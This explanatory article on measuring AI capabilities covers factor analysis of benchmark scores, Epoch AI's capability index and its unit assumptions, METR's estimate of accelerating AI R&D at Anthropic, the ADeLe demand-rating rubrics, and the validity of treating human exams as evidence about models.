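where each λ, the test's *loading*, is its correlation with the factor. Suppose tests of mathematics, coding and vision have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Mathematics should then correlate with coding at 0.72 and with vision at 0.54, and coding should correlate with vision at 0.48. If the real correlations are close to these, one number per model captures nearly everything the three tests have in common. A second coding test with a loading of 0.8 should correlate with the first at 0.64. If the real figure is 0.85, the two coding tests share something else, and the analyst needs a second factor.

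This arithmetic doesn't show what causes the factor. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but only in the deep world would a high index score help much in predicting results on a new kind of task.

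The choice of models can also create a factor. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both grow with age. Similarly, if two AI skills have nothing in common except that both improve with release date, and that date accounts for 80% of the variation in each, the skills will correlate at 0.8. Halving the spread of release dates lowers the correlation to 0.5. Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own figures. METR's results, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order.

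### One factor, two or three

Researchers disagree about how many factors underlie models' benchmark scores. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one general factor, plus a narrower one for tests of knowledge and of reading and writing. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

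Burnham used a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave all its main benchmarks a positive weight. The second was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and office tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's. Burnham takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models hadn't become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product.

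These results conflict less than the counts suggest. Burnell and colleagues' three factors correlate with each other at 0.43, 0.51 and 0.22, so they could share a higher-level general factor. The 95% interval for the lowest correlation runs from −0.14 to 0.53, about as wide as expected from 30 models, so the data can hardly settle whether they do.

The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict to unmet preconditions for this kind of analysis. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests diverse enough to cover most aspects of human intelligence, and AI may need a different set. The three analyses also used different tests and different models. An analysis can't find a vision factor if it includes no vision tests, or "Claudiness" if every developer in it has the same priorities.

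The general factor may also partly reflect model size, meaning the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). All three factors in Burnell and colleagues' analysis correlate with the logarithm of size, at 0.70, 0.49 and 0.51. Ilić and Gignac found a similar link, with diminishing returns. Kearns argues that size predicts scores so strongly that an apparent ability factor may be little more than a proxy for size.

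### How the index works

The method behind ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Its equation for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

This is the formula from item response theory without the guessing term, applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single item. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability at which a model scores 50%), and the slope α corresponds to an item's discrimination. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

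The equation can be used to compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose an old benchmark and a new one both have a slope of 1. Model P scores 88% on the old one and 12% on the new one, so its capability is 2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 2 below the new one's, and the new benchmark must be 4 units harder. Model Q has taken only the new one and scored 50%, so it is 2 units more capable than P. It should score about 98% on the old benchmark, and it can be compared with models that have taken only that one.

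Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Software estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores at once. Many sets of values fit the scores equally well, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, doesn't change any predicted score. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

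The zero is thus a convention, like that of Celsius, so ratios between scores have no meaning. On the current scale, GPT-5's score is 1.15 times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the scale in Ho and colleagues' paper, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81, a ratio of 1.46.

The index is also population-dependent, meaning its values change when other models or benchmarks enter the data. Epoch AI acknowledges in its FAQ that a model's score may shift slightly even if nobody has tested that model again. The choice of benchmarks matters more. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, although the questions and answers would be the same. When they refitted the equation 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time, the estimated pace of progress mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64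 units a year, about a fifth either side of the middle value.

### The curve sets the units

Nobody observes capability directly, so the estimated size of a capability gain depends on the curve used to convert scores into capability. Suppose a model improves from 50% to 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and its successor improves from 88% to 99%. The table compares the two gains under a logistic curve, a clipped line and a Cauchy curve. With the clipped line, the score rises linearly with capability between 0% and 100%. The Cauchy curve is S-shaped like the logistic one but approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly.

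| Assumed curve | 50% to 88% | 88% to 99% | Second step relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped line | 0.38 units | 0.11 units | 0.3 times |
| Logistic (used by ECI) | 2.0 units | 2.6 units | 1.3 times |
| Cauchy | 2.5 units | 29 units | 12 times |

The models are in the same order in every row, but progress slows down in the first row, speeds up a little in the second and speeds up sharply in the third.

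The Cauchy curve is an extreme case, but the clipped line is a plausible alternative to the logistic curve, which sets ECI's units. When Ho and colleagues fitted both to their data, the clipped line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the logistic curve explained 86.4%. Their results therefore give no reason to prefer the logistic curve.

The choice of curve matters much less in the middle of the range. When a score rises from 50% to 60% and then to 70%, the second step is 1, 1.1 or 1.2 times as large as the first, depending on the curve. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, which limits the effect of the choice. The effect is largest for the most capable models, since they are near the top of the old benchmarks and may still be near the bottom of the hardest new ones. Ho and colleagues suspect they have overestimated the difficulty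 of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has made a version of this objection to his own field since the 1990s. He argues that psychologists assume attributes such as intelligence are quantities with equal units, then fit statistical models that already contain this assumption, so a good fit does not test it. Suppose each benchmark has its own rising curve, so that an AI model with capability C gets the score F_b(C) on benchmark b. If we replace every C with its cube and adjust each curve to take the cube root first, every predicted score stays the same, but the gaps in capability between the AI models change.

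ECI rules this out by assuming that every benchmark has the same S-shape, apart from shifts and stretches. Its equal intervals come from that assumption, which is not quite true. As Ho and colleagues note, lucky guesses and faulty answer keys keep scores on some benchmarks from reaching 0% or 100%.

Michell wants psychologists to test whether a quantity exists instead of assuming it does. One possible test is whether a given gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every item. The benchmarks in ECI fail this test, since a gain of 5 ECI points multiplies the odds by about 1.5 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI. Even if the benchmarks passed, equal steps on the scale would be equal steps in log-odds, but not necessarily in ability.

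These problems don't affect rankings, but they do undermine comparisons between gaps. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-3's capability at 1.01, GPT-4's at 1.62 and GPT-5's at 2.61. The second jump is therefore 1.6 times as large as the first, yet many people found it less impressive. They suggest that the releases in between made the jump less noticeable, or that the data on early models are too sparse. It is also possible that a unit at the top of the scale represents a smaller improvement than a unit lower down.

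### How new benchmarks can mimic an acceleration

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* criticises the common practice of plotting benchmark scores over time and calculating from the curve whether progress is speeding up. ECI is a more sophisticated vertical axis than a raw score, but the benchmarks behind it change along with the models, because benchmark builders design their tests to separate the current leading models.

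This can bend the trend even if the models improve at a constant pace. Suppose models gain 9 units a year in coding and 3 in vision. An index that gives each skill half the weight rises by 6 units a year. If most new benchmarks test coding and its weight grows to 80%, the index rises by 7.8 units a year instead, and progress appears to have sped up by 30%. New benchmarks can also distort the trend if they separate models more sharply than old ones did. The equation has a slope for each benchmark to correct for this, but how well the correction works depends on how accurate it is to assume that all the curves have the same shape.

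Something like this may have happened in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that progress among the leading models accelerated 1.95-fold in April of that year, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. The first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out shortly afterwards. But benchmark builders were also releasing many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit such models. METR's time horizons had also begun to double faster, about every four months instead of seven, but this is not independent confirmation, because METR's longer tasks also require more steps than its short ones. Both scales may have shifted towards testing reasoning at the same time as models improved at it.

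Ho and colleagues also tested their method on simulated data. When capabilities began to grow twice as fast, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. When there was no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate.

### Epoch's answers

Epoch AI says the scale is linear, so "in theory" a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It does not claim that the absolute values mean anything, and it acknowledges that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the score. For example, when the index was launched, a 5-point rise corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

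The best evidence for ECI is how well it predicts scores, which shows that it captures something many tests share. Using one number for each model and the properties of each benchmark, its equation accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. A straight line from a model's ECI score to the logarithm of its METR time horizon accounts for 85% of the variation between models, compared with a median of 62% when single benchmarks with enough data are used instead.

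The straight line is weaker evidence for the units because METR also fits logistic curves. Both scales therefore space the models by log-odds, and their agreement may come from that shared choice. The index also gives readers no independent way to judge how impressive each 10-point step was, even though Epoch AI's word "impressive" refers to a standard outside the equation.

### Anthropic's index and the 1.9-fold acceleration

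The units matter a great deal in judging whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses this question with data from inside Anthropic. Much of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. A reference page titled *Epoch AI* describes such a version as covering about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the two sets, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

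Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That comparison holds only if a point gained in 2026 is worth as much as a point gained in 2024. If the later points were worth only 53% as much, progress would not have accelerated.

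METR applies its conclusion of "around twice" the old rate only to well-specified tasks, and would not be surprised by a rate closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, but the index can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

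The result also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once it included more of Anthropic's internal models. He writes that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

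Besides using the index, METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on computing power and staffing. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to judge the claim largely by AECI, the part most affected by the problem of units. Some acceleration probably occurred, since nearly every analysis found one, but the data show much less clearly whether it was slight or nearly threefold.

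### Accounting for size and adding dimensions

Kearns has tried to separate ability from size with a *structured capabilities model*. Ordinary factor analysis ignores size, so the effect of size can look like a general factor. Computer scientists have used *scaling laws*, which predict a model's scores from its size but don't account for measurement error in the benchmarks. Kearns combines the two approaches by using size to help predict a model's capabilities, and the capabilities to predict its scores, while allowing for measurement error in the scores.

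He fitted this model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. It described the data more simply than factor analysis did, and the dominant factor that had tracked size disappeared. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than the scaling-law approach did, which is useful evidence that the capabilities are more than a summary of the particular tests. But the method requires each AI model's size, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't usually publish for their leading models.

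A different repair is to give each model several numbers. Ai2's BenchMIRT (2026) does this, and so does *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which also places human test-takers on the scale. People find some benchmarks trivial that AI models find hard, so no single order of difficulty suits both. With *K* dimensions, the equation becomes

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b1 · C_m1 + … + α_bK · C_mK − D_b)

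A coding benchmark can then depend mostly on the first capability and a vision benchmark mostly on the second, so a model that is good at only one no longer looks mediocre at both.

Adding dimensions requires more data. Ho and colleagues estimated 253 values from 1,324 scores, or about five scores per value. With four dimensions, they would have had to estimate roughly 900 values from fewer than two scores each, so the result would depend heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions. A buyer who wants a ranking would also have to decide how much each dimension counts. The units of each dimension would still come from the assumed curve, so it would be no easier to tell whether coding ability has accelerated.

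## Rating what each task demands

An index's values depend on which models are in the data, even if the index has more dimensions. ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels") avoids this dependence by rating the test items before any model attempts them. Zhou and colleagues released it in March 2025, and *Nature* published it in 2026. They rate each item on 18 fixed scales, use one model's answers to estimate the level of demand it can handle on each scale, and predict how that model will do on new items.

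### Eighteen scales

Eleven of the scales describe mental abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and working out what other people think. Five describe kinds of knowledge, and the last two describe how unusual an item is and how long it takes. Each scale has a rubric that defines the ability and describes levels from 0 (not needed) to 5+, with three sample items per level. On most knowledge scales, the levels follow the stages of education, from elementary school at level 1 to graduate study at level 5. For spatial reasoning, predicting where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex mechanical device is level 5.

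OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. It rated one medical item 5 for applied science (which includes medicine), 4 for natural science, 3 for logical reasoning and 0 for spatial reasoning.

Five people also rated a sample of items and then settled on a consensus. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is the usual threshold for good agreement, the people averaged 0.83 with one another. GPT-4o averaged 0.86 with their consensus, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.83 and a small Llama model from Meta scored 0.74. GPT-4o's ratings were also fairly stable, agreeing with its original ones at 0.92 after Zhou and colleagues shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice items.

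### From answers to an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on all the items and drew 18 success curves for each model, one per scale. These are agent characteristic curves that use the rubric level as the difficulty. An item counts towards an ability's curve only if none of its other demands has a higher level. The medical item therefore counts towards a model's applied science curve but not its logic curve.

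A model's ability is roughly the level at which its curve falls to 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on 3,785 items, of which it answered 62% correctly. Adding copies of the hardest items would lower the model's average score but not its ability. Removing near-duplicates left 6,179 items, which gave nearly the same profiles as the full set.

The 18 abilities form the model's profile. In Zhou and colleagues' illustration, a system has the levels (1, 2, 4, 2) on four abilities and meets a task with the demands (0, 4, 1, 0). It exceeds the demands on three abilities but falls two levels short on the second ability, so one can predict and explain its failure. If the second ability is logical reasoning, giving the system more knowledge would not help, but it might manage a version of the task with simpler logic.

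The profiles of the real models differ in ways that an average does not show. Larger models do better on knowledge, while models trained to reason at length do better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. The reasoning models also seem better at working out what people think, although only about 300 items test this.

### Familiar, long and guessable items

An item can be easier or harder than the thinking it requires would suggest. Zhou and colleagues separate out three such nuisance factors.

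*Atypicality* is how unlikely the item is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks. A model may solve a familiar item from memory, which makes its ability look higher than it is.

*Volume* rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs for the task. An item that requires ten correct simple additions is harder than one that requires a single addition, although it needs no more mathematical skill. Benchmark builders often combine items this way when models have mastered the original ones.

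*Unguessability* is the chance that a guess will be wrong, so it is 75% for an item with four equally plausible options. Unlike the other two, it isn't one of the 18 scales and has no corresponding ability.

A predictor given only these three ratings for each item, and no information about the reasoning or knowledge involved, could still separate the models' successes from their failures fairly well. Benchmark scores therefore partly reflect the format and familiarity of the items.

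### How far 14 benchmarks measure what their authors said

The ADeLe Team used the ratings to check 14 of the benchmarks. It compared the abilities that each benchmark's authors said they were testing with the abilities that the items actually measure. The published percentages fit this formula:

validity = (abilities both stated and measured) / (abilities stated, measured or both)

SciBench, a set of university science problems, scored highest at 40%, because two of the five abilities that were either stated or measured were both stated and measured. Omni-Math scored 33%, ChemLLMBench 25%, and MMLU-Pro and a mathematics test 17% each. The other nine, including items from the SAT and the LSAT (the American college and law-school admission tests), scored 0%.

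A score of 0% sounds worse than it is. To measure an ability in this sense, a benchmark needs items at a range of levels. One civil-service examination benchmark got 0% even though it was presented as a test of logical reasoning and its items do require logic. A test whose items all need level 3 logic can separate a model at level 2 from one at level 4, but not a model at level 4 from one at level 5. The formula also penalises every unstated ability equally, even one that the subject makes unavoidable, such as mathematics in physics. The percentages are better evidence that benchmark authors describe their tests loosely than that the tests are useless.

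The ratings are more informative when they explain a contradiction. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek solved 62% of the easier problems in OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and 13% of the harder ones. Someone could cite these figures to argue either that it can reason or that it can't. Zhou and colleagues found that the easier problems mostly need reasoning at about level 3 and more of the harder ones need level 4. The model's ability lies in that range, where its success rate falls fastest, so one would expect a large drop.

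They also found that MATH500, which developers often cite to show that models can reason, mostly requires reasoning at levels 2 and 3. On RIMO, another benchmark, models did worse when they had to write proofs instead of giving a number, which the RIMO paper attributes to weak mathematical reasoning. But the proof items also require more skill in written expression and use a different grading method, so the drop could have several causes.

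### Predicting success on new items

Zhou and colleagues use the 18 ratings plus unguessability to predict whether a model will solve an item. They train a *random forest*, a method that combines many decision trees, on the model's past results. Training takes about four seconds per model on a laptop processor.

They judge the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a random item the model solved than to a random item it failed. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, but the score is not the percentage of predictions that are right. For GPT-4o, the most predictable of the 15 models, the predictor scored 0.88 on new items from tasks it had trained on, 0.85 on tasks it had never seen, and 0.83 on entirely new benchmarks.

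The table compares this predictor with others. The fine-tuned model is a Llama model trained on the text of the items. Training took 300 hours per tested model on one graphics processor. The word-vector predictor uses numerical summaries of the words in each item. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
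|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| The three nuisance factors | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The advantage over the fine-tuned model appears only on unfamiliar material, where a buyer most needs a prediction. The ratings also give better calibrated probabilities. On familiar tasks, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates was about 1 percentage point, compared with 4 for the fine-tuned model. On unseen benchmarks, the gap was 4 points for the ratings and 12 for the fine-tuned model.

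The bottom row is the most serious challenge to the 18 scales. For that row, GPT-4o gave each item a single difficulty rating from 1 to 5. The full set of ratings is clearly better on familiar tasks, but its lead shrinks to 0.05 on unseen benchmarks. For DeepSeek's two largest models in the study, the single rating did about as well as all 19. The scales are still better for explaining failures, since a single difficulty rating can't show whether a model lacks knowledge or logic.

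### Are the levels equally spaced?

Zhou and colleagues describe their scales as ratio scales and tie the levels to how rare success is among people. At level 3, for example, a random group of 1,000 people should have about a 95% chance of including someone who succeeds on an item, which implies a success rate of 0.3%, since 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. Each further level should make success ten times rarer.

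Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tested this with human results from school and reasoning tests. Several of them, including Zhou, also worked on ADeLe. They estimated how much rarer success becomes with each level:

| Scale | Estimated factor per level | Effect of two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for all scales | 10 | 100 times rarer |
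| Volume | 32 | about 1,000 times rarer |
| Attention | 17 | about 290 times rarer |
| Knowledge | 5 | about 25 times rarer |
| Comprehension | about 1 | hardly any rarer |

If these estimates are right, a model whose profile has a 4 for both volume and comprehension is not necessarily equally strong in both. Fixing this would require a different conversion for each scale, or new rubrics.

The estimates are rough. Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to extrapolate from the people who took the tests. They checked the method by having the models infer a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup. The typical error was 3 to 4 percentage points on a set of public reasoning tests and 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international school test. Even an error of 3 points is ten times the intended success rate at level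 3. The study is good evidence that the scales don't share a common unit, but it doesn't show precisely how far apart the levels are.

ADeLe's successful predictions don't show that the distances between its levels are meaningful, because a random forest uses only the order of the levels. Each decision tree splits the data using conditions such as whether the logic demand is above 3. If someone renumbered the levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, the trees could make the same splits.

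The rubrics also lump together everything from level 5 upwards, yet some models have abilities above 5. To extend the curve beyond the last items, Zhou and colleagues add an imaginary result of 0% at level 20 and give it as much weight as all the real levels combined. A model that gets 90% right at every level from 1 to 5 would then have an ability of about 9.5, but moving the imaginary result to level 10 would lower that to about 6.5. Little can therefore be inferred from an ability well above 5, except that the available items were too easy for the model.

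### Whose idea of difficulty?

GPT-4o was trained on human writing and applies rubrics that people wrote, with levels based on human schooling and working time. Its agreement with human raters shows that it interprets the rubrics much as they do, but both could be wrong in the same way about what is hard for a machine.

Zhou and colleagues reply that the ratings should be judged by whether they predict success, since there are no true levels to compare them with and people are not the standard either. By that test, human ideas of difficulty apply quite well to models. When they looked at items where a given demand was the highest, they found that on 17 of the 18 scales, models tended to do worse as its level rose.

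The exception was spatial reasoning. Zhou and colleagues point out that few of their items depend on it heavily. The rubric may also be at fault, since Romero and colleagues found that people's success rates hardly change with the spatial level either. If so, the exception is not due to a difference between what is hard for machines and what is hard for people.

Another concern is that GPT-4o both rated the items and took the test, and it was the most predictable model. It might have rated items as hard because they were hard for it. But GPT-4o was still the most predictable when DeepSeek-V3 supplied the ratings, again with an AUROC of 0.88. GPT-4o also did not fail noticeably more often on items where its ratings differed from the human consensus.

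Individual ratings can still be badly wrong. The human consensus was that a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilisation needed no applied science, but GPT-4o rated that demand at 4. Atypicality is even harder to rate, because GPT-4o can only guess what was in another model's training data.

### Tasks that need several abilities

Few items test one ability in isolation, so a failure can be attributed to the wrong ability. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives the example of an item that needs level 4 in formal science, such as mathematics, and level 3 in natural science. A model with a 6 in formal science and a 1 in natural science will probably fail because it doesn't know the natural science. But formal science is the higher demand, so the failure lowers the model's formal-science score and doesn't count towards its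 natural-science score.

The rule also treats an item that needs level 5 logic and little else the same as one that needs level 5 in everything. And it can't account for shortcuts. A model might calculate the distance between two villages from data in several documents, or it might have memorized the distance in training.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method becomes less accurate when items mix several demands. They argue that with six levels on each of 18 scales, there are about 100 trillion possible combinations, and items that need only one ability are so rare that keeping only those would mean discarding most of the data. But keeping mixed items makes a profile depend on which items are in the set, even though it doesn't depend on other models. If someone added many items that combine mathematics with difficult physics, the mathematics score of a model that is weak in physics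 would fall.

Combining the abilities afterwards is no easier. In the example with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and demands (0, 4, 1, 0), a standard logistic curve gives chances of 73%, 12%, 95% and 88% for the four abilities. Multiplying them, as a measurement layout does when every ability is necessary, gives a 7% chance of success. Zhou and colleagues tried one simple formula that takes the geometric mean instead. Ignoring guessing, this gives 52%, because the three high chances largely offset the low one. Across the 15 models, the geometric mean separated successes from failures moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.74, but its probabilities were off by about 21 percentage points on average. The random forest needs no chosen formula because it learns from the data how demands combine. It can therefore predict well even where the profile is wrong about which ability led to a success or failure.

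### Other uses and newer systems

The most practical use an outside group has found for the rubrics is making testing cheaper. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat et al., 2025) rates every item in a benchmark on 16 of the scales and groups items with similar demands. It then tests a model on one item from each group and uses the results to estimate the model's score on the whole benchmark. The estimate was off by 3.2 percentage points on average with 0.25% of the items from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and by 2.9 points with 2% of Humanity's Last Exam. These estimates are accurate enough to tell a model scoring 60% from one scoring 40%, but not to rank two models three points apart.

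Earlier methods of choosing a small sample need results from many other models. Bean and colleagues' method needs only the ratings, so it also works on a benchmark that nobody has used yet, and it costs less than an eighteenth as much to set up. Its success shows that the ratings help identify which items resemble each other, but it doesn't test whether the scales measure the abilities they are named after.

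*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the rubrics in a study of AI systems' propensities, meaning what the systems tend to do rather than what they can do.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* tracks 21 models and finds that the best ability scores have risen in nearly straight lines. On the volume scale, where each level is about ten times as much human working time, a straight line means exponential growth in task length, as METR also found. On the other scales, a straight line shows steady progress only if the levels are equally spaced. The post also calculates a profile for an imaginary pupil aged 13 or 14 who can solve every TIMSS question that at least a fifth of pupils solve. The best models overtook this pupil in 2023 and 2024 on every ability that could be compared. The post favours this comparison over Romero and colleagues' world-population estimates,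 which it describes as too fragile for now.

The 15 models in the original study all predate March 2025, and the best, OpenAI's o1, already answered 84% of the items correctly. No item has a rating above 5, so the set can't show where much stronger models begin to fail. Predictions were also worse for models that reason at length. On unseen benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.71 for o1 and 0.83 for GPT-4o, a gap that Zhou and colleagues attribute mainly to a shortage of sufficiently difficult and varied items. Newer models also reason at length and fail even fewer of the items, so the published results may overstate how well their performance can be predicted.

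Agent tasks raise a different difficulty. ADeLe's items are all text, and the models answered them without tools. GPT-4o can judge an exam question's demands by reading it, but the instruction "find out why this program crashes" gives little indication of the work involved. The demands become clear only as the agent investigates, and they depend on which tools it has. A rater might need to see a record of a successful attempt, but another agent could succeed by an easier route.

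Zhou and colleagues propose extending the scales with a second rubric that sorts items now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+, which would leave existing ratings below 5 unchanged. The ADeLe Team has asked other researchers to help write versions for agents and for systems that handle images or control robots. It also says the initial list of abilities matters less than checking which ones predict success for a particular model and set of tasks. That makes the method easier to adapt to agents, but if each kind of system has its own list, the systems' profiles will be harder to compare.

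## Checking the scale against outside evidence

Suppose a company announces that its model can do a lawyer's work because it passes the bar exam. That claim is about work in offices and courtrooms, so someone has to check it against evidence from outside the exam.

### Starting from the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues begin with the claim someone wants to make and ask what evidence it needs. They cite Cronbach and Meehl's remark that one does not validate a test, "but only a principle for making inferences".

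The evaluator first decides whether the claim concerns something observable or a construct, such as general reasoning, and then compares the claim with what the test measured. For example, GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To claim that a model can answer such questions, the evaluator mostly has to show that GPQA covers the three subjects properly and that the result holds under other conditions. To claim that the model can answer scientific questions in general, the evaluator has to show that GPQA scores predict success on other scientific questions, such as those in real graduate exams. A claim about general reasoning needs much more, including evidence that the scores reflect reasoning instead of memorised facts.

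"A lawyer's work" is too vague to observe. A firm could replace it with "supervising lawyers would accept at least 95% of the model's draft leases without substantial changes". It could test this by having lawyers review a few hundred drafts, and the model's bar exam score would hardly matter. An indirect test is useful mainly when the direct one is too expensive, too slow or too dangerous. The company's broad claim has no direct test, so the evaluator has to gather several kinds of evidence.

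### Four kinds of evidence

*Content validity* is how well a test covers the domain it is claimed to measure. The American bar exam has traditionally combined multiple-choice questions on legal rules with essays and short drafting exercises. These cover the law a new lawyer should know reasonably well, but they cover the job poorly. The exam supplies the facts of each case, whereas a lawyer has to get them from a client who may be confused or lying. Candidates also can't do their own research or negotiate with anyone. Poor coverage is common in AI testing too. ADeLe's audit of 14 benchmarks found little overlap between the abilities their developers named and those the items measured.

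*Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same thing. If the exam measures legal ability, lawyers who don't know which model wrote which memo should give higher ratings to legal memos from models with higher exam scores. Agreement with other legal benchmarks is weaker evidence. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that if the older tests don't measure what their names suggest, a new test that agrees with them probably doesn't either.

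*Discriminant validity* is independence from measures of different things. Suppose that across 30 models, exam scores (*x*) correlate at 0.80 with the quality of legal memos (*y*). Suppose a general-knowledge quiz (*z*) correlates at 0.90 with the exam and 0.85 with the memos. The correlation between exam and memos among models with equal general knowledge is then

(*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ𝓏 · *r*ᵧ𝓏) / √((1 − *r*ₓ𝓏²)(1 − *r*ᵧ𝓏²)) = (0.80 − 0.765) / 0.23 ≈ 0.15

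The impressive figure of 0.80 would mostly reflect general knowledge, and a law firm could learn nearly as much from the quiz.

*Predictive validity* is the degree to which scores forecast later outcomes, such as how often a partner has to redo the model's work. For a buyer this is usually the most persuasive evidence, and Salaudeen and colleagues note that a test can be useful for prediction even if experts disagree about which construct it measures. Two things can hide a real relationship. If every current model scores above 90% on the exam, the scores vary too little to predict much. The outcome may also be hard to judge consistently. Even if exam ability and work quality were perfectly related, the correlation an evaluator could expect to see is only

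√(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome)

If the exam has a reliability of 0.9 and the partners' judgements have a reliability of 0.5, that limit is 0.67.

### When people and machines take the same test

The company's claim sounds reasonable because it is roughly true of people. Someone who passes the bar exam has usually finished law school and can talk to a client, and seldom invents a precedent, so the exam doesn't have to test for any of this. A language model might know as much law and still make up a case. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that AI had invented. They connect such incidents with the trust that AI results on human exams encourage, though the Wyoming case alone doesn't show that exam results led the lawyers to trust the software.

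*Measurement invariance* is the requirement that a test measure the same quality in the same way in different groups. If X is the score, ξ the quality and *g* the group, a test is invariant when

F(X | ξ, *g*) = F(X | ξ)

where F is the distribution of scores. Two test-takers with the same ability then have the same chance of any given score, whichever group they belong to. Researchers often check this with a simple model of each item:

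Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here αᵢ is the expected score at zero ability, λᵢ is how much the score rises with each unit of ability, and εᵢ is random error. For full invariance, these properties have to be the same in both groups.

Suppose law graduates with ability ξ score 20 + 10ξ on an essay section, while AI models with ability ξ score 50 + 5ξ, perhaps because the models have memorised thousands of sample essays. A graduate who scores 60 has an ability of 4, but a model with the same score has an ability of 2. A ten-point improvement represents one unit of ability in the graduate and two in the model. If the formulas differed only in their constants, 20 and 50, equal improvements would represent equal gains in ability, but equal scores would still represent different abilities.

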